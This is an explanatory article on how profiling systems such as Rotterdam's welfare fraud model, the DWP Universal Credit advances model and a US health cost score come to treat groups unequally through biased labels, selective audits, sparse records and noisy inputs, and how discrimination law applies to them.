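# Profiling and discrimination in data-driven systems: how bias enters the data and what fairness requires

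## How profiles are made from personal data and when their use is discrimination

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, drive safely, do a job well or claim a benefit they are not owed. Banks, insurers, advertisers, hospitals, tax offices and welfare agencies use it, often because checking everyone would cost far more than checking only those who look risky. Discrimination, in the legal sense, is worse treatment tied to a characteristic that the law protects, such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability. A profile may lead an organisation to suspect or reject members of one group more often than members of another. Whether this is discrimination depends on how the profile was made and how it is used.

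### What counts as profiling

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" used "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". These aspects include work performance, finances, health, reliability and movements. British law uses the same definition. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), in which EU privacy regulators explained the new law, split the definition into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the purpose of evaluating a person. Many borderline cases depend on the purpose. A data broker that files each customer under a category of interests and sells the result is profiling, while a shop that counts its customers by age and sex to get an overall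 picture is not.

Automated decisions and profiling overlap but are not the same. A speeding fine based only on a camera reading need not involve profiling. In the Working Party's example, it becomes a decision based on profiling if the size of the fine depends on the driver's habits over time or on other recent offences. Guidance from the British regulator, the ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, gives the example of a computer that marks multiple-choice exams against a preset pass mark, which is also automated but does not involve profiling. Human involvement does not by itself take an activity outside the definition of profiling. If a bank employee decides on a mortgage after looking at a credit score, the score is still a profile.

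People worry mostly about the inference in profiling, which the Working Party describes as a deduction about someone from "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". This creates new personal data that the person never supplied and may never see.

The EU is amending the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

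### Written rules and learned models

Profiling does not require machine learning. More than twenty years ago, the Dutch employment agency UWV made a "fraudescorekaart", or fraud scorecard, available across the country. It used a set of risk variables with fixed weights to give each benefit recipient a risk score. Agencies used it on hundreds of thousands of people. The Netherlands phased it out nationally in 2020, although some municipalities kept using software with the same scoring algorithm. People choose the variables and weights in such a scorecard, so a claimant or a judge can ask the reasons for each choice. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* looked into those reasons and concluded that the scores were based on junk science.

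In a learned model, a computer sets the weights using past cases. Officials still choose what to predict, whose records to use and which facts about people to include. The computer then adjusts the weights until the output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. If people with a certain housing history were more often found to have committed fraud in those cases, the model can give that history a weight without anyone deciding that such people deserve more suspicion. Anything that distorted the records will also distort the weight.

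### From the claimant's file to the investigator's visit

Rotterdam used a learned model of this kind from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model is unusually well documented because the city shared the source code and the model itself with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and then accidentally shared the training data too.

The population was the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The training records covered only people the city had already investigated, a much narrower group that the newsroom found unrepresentative of recipients in general. The model took 315 inputs, the pieces of information that go into the score, from each person's file. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, some with remarks on physical appearance. Each past case also had a label, the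 recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The label was either "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" included people who had broken the rules unintentionally.

Training then produced 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was female, and assigned a value at the end of each path. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the trees' combined values gave a score between 0 and 1. An agency tests such a score against known outcomes before relying on it. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection.

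To act on scores, an agency needs a threshold above which it flags a person. Rotterdam ranked everybody and investigated people from the top tenth of the list, about 1,000 a year on average. Some people will always be in the top tenth, however honest the city's claimants are. Amsterdam later tested a smaller model with 15 inputs and used a fixed cut-off instead. Lighthouse Reports found that applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

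The action that follows a flag varies. In Rotterdam it could be a request for bank statements, or a home visit in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the end of the benefit. The British system is milder, and a flag prompts a review. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and a high score sends the request to an employee who approves or declines it. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, that employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. The department also told a member of parliament in October 2026 that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*,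 2026).

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality* describes how civil servants in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing why the scores were high. It notes that officials in that position tend to fall back on ethnic stereotypes.

The last step feeds back into the first, because each check records whether fraud was found, and that record can become a label for the next version of the model. The department trains the British model on the outcomes of past advances and retrains it when performance drops or a fairness check finds disparities. People who are not checked leave no such record. To get some information about them, the department adds a random control group to the high-risk referrals. Measured against this group, the model is about three times as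 effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reported that the advances model, begun in 2021, was still running in April 2026. By November the department was testing another model to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

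### Seven sources of harm

When a system like Rotterdam's treats groups unequally, the usual diagnosis is that the data is biased, which is too vague to act on. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, show why with two imagined cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women. Adding records of more women improves the model, because it had been trained on too few. In the second, her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as unsuitable. He also adds records of more women, but nothing changes, because the model was trained on skewed ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the added records contain the same skew.

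The paper expresses the same point in notation. A function *s* draws a sample from the population, *r* turns people's real qualities into recorded inputs, and *t* turns them into recorded labels. The computer learns a model *f*, and *h* turns the model's output into a decision about someone. Collecting more data of the same kind changes only *s*. If the fault is in *t*, the new cases are labeled in the same faulty way as the old ones.

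Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm in this process. The table shows where each arises in the pipeline of a benefit-fraud score, with hypothetical examples.

| Source of harm | Where it enters | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The population, before anyone keeps a record | The records are accurate but the world is unequal: people in unstable work make more reporting errors, so the model sends inspectors to them. |
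| Representation bias | The records | The file holds too few people of some kind, and the model performs worse for them. |
| Measurement bias | The inputs and the label | A recorded fact is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or its quality varies by group: a district with more inspections shows more errors. |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things: irregular income may suggest concealment in one trade and ordinary seasonal work in another. |
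| Learning bias | Training | The training goal, such as accuracy over all claimants, widens the gap between groups in how well the model works. |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test cases do not resemble the people whom the agency will score, or one average hides failures in a small group. |
| Deployment bias | Threshold and action | Staff use the score for something its makers did not intend, or trust it too much. |

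The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and one system can fall into several at once. Rotterdam's training file raises at least two separate concerns, about who was in it and what the label "yes fraud" meant.

Suresh and Guttag keep the word "bias" out of habit while calling it "heavily overloaded". Much confusion comes from two of its senses: systematic error, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, and unfair disadvantage, which is what people usually mean when they use the word morally. Historical bias, in their framework, is the kind that can be unfair without any statistical error, because it can arise even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled.

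More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of beneficiaries. A model trained on this data will tend to flag too many people when it is applied to the real population. That is a statistical error whether or not it affects one group more than others, and Lighthouse Reports judged that a higher threshold would easily have fixed it. The differences between Dutch and immigrant applicants were harder to explain.

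A system can have good overall accuracy and still be unfair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a credit model that maximises profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflects redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law forbids certain treatment of people on certain grounds, here called protected traits, but not bias as such. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Other countries' lists differ somewhat.

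Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An agency that added points to every woman's risk score would be doing this, even if a computer had derived the extra points from past cases. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model came close to this. Lighthouse Reports scored everyone in the training file twice, once as a man and once as a woman with all else the same, and found that gender was one of the characteristics that could raise a score. The reporters had no data on whether women in the city committed fraud more often. That hardly affects whether the treatment is direct discrimination, since a woman whose score goes up because she is a woman is worse off on account of her sex even if women do commit fraud more often on average. It does not settle whether Rotterdam broke the law, because Dutch authorities had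 wide leeway to use sensitive characteristics against welfare fraud.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A model that raises the risk score of anyone with poor Dutch does not use ethnicity, but the people it affects are mostly of foreign origin. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights concluded that selecting people as high-risk by language "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of origin (and thus race)". A model can also learn such a rule from its training data. The Council of Europe warns that a fraud detector trained on records in which some groups are over-represented is likely to build its risk profiles around poverty or an immigrant background.

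Most of the dispute is over the words "without sufficient justification". An inquiry into indirect discrimination starts with unequal results, and an agency can reply that its rule serves a legitimate purpose well enough to justify the disadvantage. Legal systems differ on how strong that justification must be.

Whether the British advances model discriminates is unsettled. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into it after complaints. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records an assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. Yet the department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), had found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although the two groups had their requests rejected at equivalent rates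 once referred. The assessment covers the year to March 2025, and in it the department promised to retrain the model, so the assurance may concern a later version. Still, leaving nationality out of the inputs does not guarantee equal referral rates. The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It could test only one protected trait, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

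Computer scientists use the American legal terms more loosely than lawyers do. For Ferrara, disparate impact means unequal outcomes, and a model is free of disparate treatment only if its internal logic does not depend on group membership "either directly or indirectly". The Dutch language rule, which the Dutch institute called indirect discrimination, could count as disparate treatment under this definition.

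### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps show what people disagree about when they call a score fair or unfair. An agency pays benefits to 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and the groups differ in a protected trait. The agency has overpaid 100 people in A and 200 in B. A model scores everyone, and the agency applies the same threshold to both groups. It flags 100 people in A, of whom 50 were overpaid, and 200 in B, of whom 100 were overpaid.

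| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overpaid and flagged (correct flag) | 50 | 100 |
| Overpaid but not flagged (missed) | 50 | 100 |
| Not overpaid but flagged (wrong flag) | 50 | 100 |
| Not overpaid and not flagged (correctly left alone) | 850 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question, here 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B. The example does not specify why the rates differ. An overpayment may be due to fraud or an honest mistake, and people in B will make more honest mistakes if they more often have changing hours or complicated households.

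The agency chooses the threshold, and changing it changes several rows of the table. If the agency lowered it, it would catch more of the 150 overpaid people it now misses, but it would also send letters or inspectors to more of the 1,550 people it now rightly leaves alone. If the agency raised it, it would stop flagging some of the 150 people it now flags wrongly, but it would miss more overpayments.

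The table is unrealistic in that it shows who was really overpaid, even among people nobody checked. A real agency knows at best what its staff concluded about the cases they opened. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the payment, and it has no comparable verdict on most of the requests the model lets through. It also doesn't know its base rate, the proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent. Its most senior official told Parliament that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure this (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It infers the level from wider fraud statistics, and the estimate for 2024/25 ranged from nothing to £60 million.

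## How the outcome a model predicts is chosen and recorded

The organisation that uses a learned model usually cares about something that is not recorded, such as whether a claimant is cheating, how ill a patient will become, or whether an applicant would do the job well. Somebody therefore has to choose a database column to stand in for it as the label. Developers can measure how well the model predicts this label, but usually not how well it predicts what the organisation cares about. Testing the model on held-back records does not help, because those records contain the same stand-in.

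### Making "good" and "fraud" countable

The best-known account of this choice is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on how American employment discrimination law handles data mining. They summarised its argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). Employers want "good" employees, but a computer needs a measurable definition, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or the number of months before someone quits. Reasonable people will disagree about which measure is right, and each can affect protected groups differently, sometimes in ways that nobody notices in advance. Evolv, whose customers had high staff turnover, chose to predict quitting. That label would count against a woman who left because her manager treated her badly, while a label based on sales would favour whoever had the best sales territory.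 Barocas and Selbst conclude that an employer must consider such effects when it defines the target, because it will be too late to avoid them afterwards.

Labels based on someone's opinion can also carry prejudice, like the skewed ratings in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. Barocas and Selbst write that the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth", meaning as the facts against which to judge a prediction. They see no obvious way to correct such records afterwards, because that would require knowing whom the employer would have hired without the prejudice.

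Benefit fraud is also hard to record, even though fraud seems a more factual matter than being good at a job. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, compares benefit fraud with credit card fraud. A suspicious card payment is a single event, and the bank can ask the customer about it the same day. A benefit claim runs for months or years, and fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which may take a court to establish. Agencies therefore tend to use mistakes as a proxy for fraud, as Rotterdam did with its label. The Dutch tax authority built its childcare benefits model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones, and the more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its supposed risk of fraud.

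Training a model to predict errors as well as fraud favours people with fixed working hours and simple households, who make fewer honest mistakes. An agency can have good reasons to look for both, since an overpayment costs the same either way. But a high score from such a model is a poor reason to suspect someone of a crime, even if it is a good reason to send them a letter asking for corrections.

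Over two years starting in 2013, an automated Michigan system called MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of defrauding the state's unemployment insurance and demanded repayment plus 400 percent penalties. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. The system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, but that explains only part of the failure, because the system also had incomplete data and made faulty calculations. Gilman adds that before the pandemic, most of what American agencies called benefit fraud was either honest error or theft by insiders such as caseworkers.

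### A health score that predicted cost

The most detailed evidence on the effects of label choice comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers there run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use commercial scoring tools to find the patients who most need them. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

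Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. Unusually, they had its inputs, its label and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider their patients for it.

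The team compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

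When Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with cost instead of health, the difference nearly vanished. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, so the score was about right as a forecast of spending for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including difficulty seeing a doctor because of transport, work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

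To show the size of the gap, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better score would not necessarily produce 46.5 percent, because the swaps were based on how ill patients actually were that year, which is not known when a model makes its prediction.

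In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained three new models, changing only the label. The table shows which people each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
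| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although none of the models used race. The model that predicted illness was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the programme is for.

The manufacturer reran the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined cost with health, without changing the rest of the model. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions, by the paper's measure, than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

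The hospital's doctors, who had the final say, corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who ended up in the programme, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

Cost was an understandable choice of label because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers record cost reliably. The whole industry used it. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, so a product that predicted illness would probably have scored worse.

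Two later papers returned to this case. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) kept the cost label but varied the inputs. It trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested them on whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some inputs can improve both accuracy and fairness, even though more information normally helps. This is probably because some inputs predict cost mainly by revealing who gets care easily. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method meant to expose a distorted label early. Records of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, were enough to tell which of the three labels in the table was least distorted. Both approaches work only if someone has recorded a better label, at least for testing. Because both papers examine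 a known problem, neither shows how common it is in other scores.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because many are recorded only when a doctor diagnoses them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this for diabetes, using an American health survey in which every participant had a blood test. The paper compares the blood tests with the scores of a model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, ethnicity and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A developer who had only the diagnoses could have found the model well calibrated and missed these errors.

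### People whose outcome nobody knows

The survey could reveal this because everyone took the test. Most organisations check only some people, and they choose whom. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees how people work only if it hires them. A court that detains a defendant before trial cannot learn whether he would have turned up. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2017 definition by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which the recorded outcomes are "a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in research on medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. Police patrols that generate their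 own arrest data are a related case.

Decisions can also change the outcome itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this complication separately. If a care programme keeps a patient out of hospital, the patient's file shows low costs and good health for that year. A model that does not account for the programme may learn that similar patients do not need help.

A hypothetical example shows how selective labels can create a difference between groups. An agency pays benefits to 1,000 people in group C and 1,000 in group D. It has overpaid 10 percent of each group, so the base rates are equal, unlike those of groups A and B in the earlier example. Without knowing who was overpaid, officials audit 200 people in C and 400 in D, and find 20 overpayments in C and 40 in D.

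| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overpaid | 100 | 100 |
| Audited | 200 | 400 |
| Overpayments found | 20 | 40 |
| Overpaid but not audited | 80 | 60 |
| Recorded rate if everyone not audited counts as clean | 2% | 4% |
| Rate among people audited | 10% | 10% |

If the agency records everyone it did not audit as clean, D looks twice as risky as C only because more of its members are audited. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes such data by setting the recorded label equal to the true outcome multiplied by selection, which is 1 for people who were checked and 0 for everyone else. Anyone unchecked is therefore recorded as 0, whatever they did. In the example, the recorded rate is the true rate times the audit rate, or 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 in C and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 in D. A model with any input that separates the groups, such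 as a postcode, will give people in D higher scores. If the agency tests the model on the same file, the scores will look justified.

In this example, the developer can fix the problem by dropping everyone who was not audited, which leaves both groups with a rate of 10 percent. This works only because the officials chose whom to audit without knowing who was likely to have been overpaid. Suppose instead that they had good tip-offs about people in C and found 40 overpayments in their 200 audits there, while the 400 audits in D still turned up 40. Dropping the unaudited people would then leave rates of 20 percent in C and 10 percent in D, so C would look twice as risky, although the true rates have not changed.

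Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples, such as giving extra weight to audited people who resemble those the officials passed over. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can get exact answers only by assuming that officials knew nothing relevant beyond what is in the file, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. Tip-offs that never reach the file would violate the first assumption. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the officials knew. For instance, if officials never audit pensioners, there are no audited pensioners to give extra weight to.

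De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest filling some of the gaps with experts' own judgement where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if they agree because they are right, but it would also turn any prejudice they share into data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers instead. A strict official opens some files that a lenient colleague would leave closed. If files are assigned at random, the strict official's findings give some information about the people the lenient one passed over, but none about people whom every official would leave alone.

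### Random audits and their limits

The most direct remedy is to audit some people at random. With 200 random audits in each of groups C and D, the agency should find about 20 overpayments per group, and neither tip-offs nor habit can influence who enters the data. However, about 360 of the 400 people would go through an audit even though the agency had paid them correctly. Small samples are also imprecise. If the true rate is 10 percent, 200 audits will usually give a result between about 6 and 14 percent. An agency that found 16 cases in one group and 24 in the other could not safely conclude that the groups differ.

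Amnesty International objects to treating the results of random checks as ground truth, even when the sample is large. Random selection removes bias in who gets checked, but it does not change how officials check, what they count as a violation, or the social conditions that make some people more likely to break a rule. Suppose officials audit 200 random people in each group, but visit homes in D and only read bank statements in C, where the statements reveal half of the overpayments. They will find about 10 cases in C and 20 in D, so D will again look twice as risky, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

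Random sampling does not correct for honest errors filed as fraud either. Suppose officials use the same methods everywhere and find 20 overpayments in each sample of 200, of which 10 in C and 5 in D were deliberate. If they file all 40 as fraud, the records show a fraud rate of 10 percent in both groups, although the real rates are 5 percent in C and 2.5 percent in D. The result of a blood test for diabetes does not depend on what the nurse expected, but benefit agencies have no such test for fraud, so an official has to judge what a claimant intended.

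There is an ongoing dispute in the Netherlands about how much random samples can prove. Algorithm Audit, an NGO that works closely with the Dutch government, uses statistical tests to check whether the criteria in a risk profile are linked to the violation. It examined the profile that DUO, the student finance agency, had used to look for misuse of student grants. The tests did not support two of the criteria, age and type of education. A third, the distance between a student's address and the parents' home, had predictive value, but Algorithm Audit rejected it because it was strongly correlated with migration background.

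Amnesty International complains that such tests make a profile look objective when nobody has explained why its criteria should matter. Algorithm Audit answered that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk, to avoid confusing correlation with causation. Amnesty International finds this too vague, because an agency need not rule out other explanations. It argues that until an agency does, everyone should assume that patterns in a random sample are spurious. That seems too strong if the aim is only to estimate how often officials would find an overpayment, which requires no theory of causes. The argument is more convincing when an agency uses the pattern to justify singling people out. Amnesty International does accept random selection as a replacement for risk profiles in deciding whom to check.

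## Who is in the data and how well they are measured

Even if an agency audited people at random and checked every case with equal care, its model could work worse for some groups than for others. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the cause can be representation bias (too few people from the group in the training data), measurement bias (less accurate inputs for that group) or aggregation bias (one formula for groups that need different ones).

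### Groups that hardly appear in the records

A group can be scarce in a dataset because the developer collected data in the wrong place, or because its members were less likely to enter the records. It can also be scarce because it is a small share of the population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5 percent are pregnant. Even a perfect random sample will contain few pregnant people, and more accurate predictions for them will only slightly reduce the average error that the model is trained to minimise.

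Young people were underrepresented in the training data for Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. People under 27 made up 6.93 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a proportional sample would have included about 880 of them among the 12,707 people in the training file. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the technical account of Lighthouse Reports' investigation, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues counted 52. Yet age was the model's most important input, with nearly three times the impact of the next one. Changing only people's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

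Fifty-two people are too few to estimate the rate of violations precisely. If they were a random sample and half had broken the rules, the true rate among young recipients could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36 to 64 percent. With 880 people, the range would be roughly 47 to 53 percent. The 52 were probably not a random sample either, because the file mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme investigations", which could target, for instance, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the file had a violation on record, compared with around 21 percent of those the city had picked at random.

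The score does not show this uncertainty. A decision tree either groups the 52 with the next youngest people in the file or splits them off based on a few cases, and either way a 24-year-old's score looks as precise as anyone else's.

### Inputs that are noisier for one group

A model can have plenty of records from a group and still know little about each member. Suppose an employer tests applicants from two hypothetical groups, E and F. True ability averages 50 in both and varies equally widely, but the test measures it better in E. Statisticians call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people the test's reliability. Here it is 0.8 in E and 0.4 in F. The best prediction of someone's ability moves their score towards the group average, and moves it further when the test is less reliable:

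predicted ability = average + reliability × (score − average)

For an applicant who scores 80, this gives 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 in E and 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62 in F. To reach a prediction of 70, an applicant from E needs a score of 75 and one from F needs 100. The economist Edmund Phelps described this mechanism, now called statistical discrimination, in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). It can occur without prejudice or arithmetic mistakes, but it requires the employer to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which can be direct discrimination if the groups differ in a protected trait.

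Noise does not always disadvantage the group as a whole. The last two rows of the table assume that true ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction for a score of 80 | 74 | 62 |
| Prediction for a score of 20 | 26 | 38 |
| Accepted if the employer requires a prediction above 60 | 23% | 15% |
| Accepted if the employer requires a prediction above 40 | 77% | 85% |

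About 25 percent of each group are actually above 60, so a strict employer overlooks many able people in F. A lenient employer accepts more people from F than from E, because the noisy test also makes weak applicants harder to identify.

In credit scoring, for example, a lender has less information about people with a "thin file", a credit report with few loans or a short history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined a widely used American credit score using the credit reports of 50 million people, linked to mortgage and demographic records. For rejected mortgage applicants, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans. They measured the score's predictive power by, roughly, how often it ranks someone who later defaults as riskier than someone who does not. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants.

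Blattner and Nelson then tested whether a better model would help. They trained a separate model for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but this barely narrowed the gap in predictive power, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in the files, such as the number of loans, the length of the history and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people with no default on file. The paper suggests that lenders may report defaults differently across groups, and that default may be harder to predict in some groups.

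To estimate how the noise affects applicants, the researchers modeled a mortgage lender's decisions. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would shrink the disparities in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had turned down even though lending to them made economic sense. These figures come from a simulation that assumes bell-shaped noise and a lender who knows how precise each group's scores are, and it leaves out interest rates. It also holds real differences in default risk constant, so more precise scores would not remove the part of the approval gap that comes from those differences.

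### One formula for different groups

The employer in the example could ignore group membership and fit one formula to everyone. With equal numbers of applicants from E and F, the formula would predict 66 for anyone who scored 80, which is 8 points too low for people in E and 4 too high for people in F. A shared formula mostly fits the larger group, so if E had nine times as many applicants as F, the prediction would be about 72. That is close to right for people in E but 10 points too high for people in F.

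The error can be harder to spot when the input is language. Suresh and Guttag describe research on the Twitter posts of young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were sometimes lyrics by a local rapper, and certain emojis had local meanings. The researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, because general language software would have missed this context.

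A developer can let the formula differ between groups, but each group's formula then rests on fewer cases. Decision trees can do this without anyone planning it. A tree in Rotterdam's model could split people by gender, then score women on children and relationships and men on language and finances. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, explains that being male could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's. Letting the formula differ is of little use for a group with only 52 members in the file. It also didn't help much in Blattner and Nelson's credit data, where the main problem was information missing from the files.

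### What Rotterdam's inputs recorded

Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, for instance of a person's ability to convince and influence others. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the system turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as the opposite comment. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their comments would feed into a fraud score.

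Braun and colleagues found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields such as "attitude". Leaving these fields empty slightly raised the score of the migrant worker they had invented to test the model.

About 20 inputs concerned language, including how well people spoke, wrote and understood Dutch and how many of their appointments were about the city's language requirement. Another input stored the person's language as a number. Half of the people had a 0, and the city did not know what the 0 meant. People with this code were over-represented among those with high scores.

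To separate the effect of one trait from the effects of traits that go with it, the reporters changed that trait alone for everyone in the file, as they had done with gender. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the whole file. When the reporters recorded everyone as having one child, the share above the threshold was only 1.09 times the normal share, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents share. Language had a stronger effect by itself. The model flagged people more than 1.5 times as often when the reporters recorded them as not having met the language requirement as when they recorded them as having met it 720 days earlier. Setting all the language inputs to "poor" instead of "strong" made a flag about 2.2 times as likely.

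The investigation also started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his traits one after another. He initially ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000, and the city might investigate anyone whose rank number was above about 27,000.

| Change to the typical man | Places closer to investigation |
|---|---:|
| **Towards a struggling single mother** | |
| Female | 4,542 |
| Two children | 2,134 |
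| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 |
| **Towards a recent migrant** | |
| Migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 |
| Roommates, in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 |

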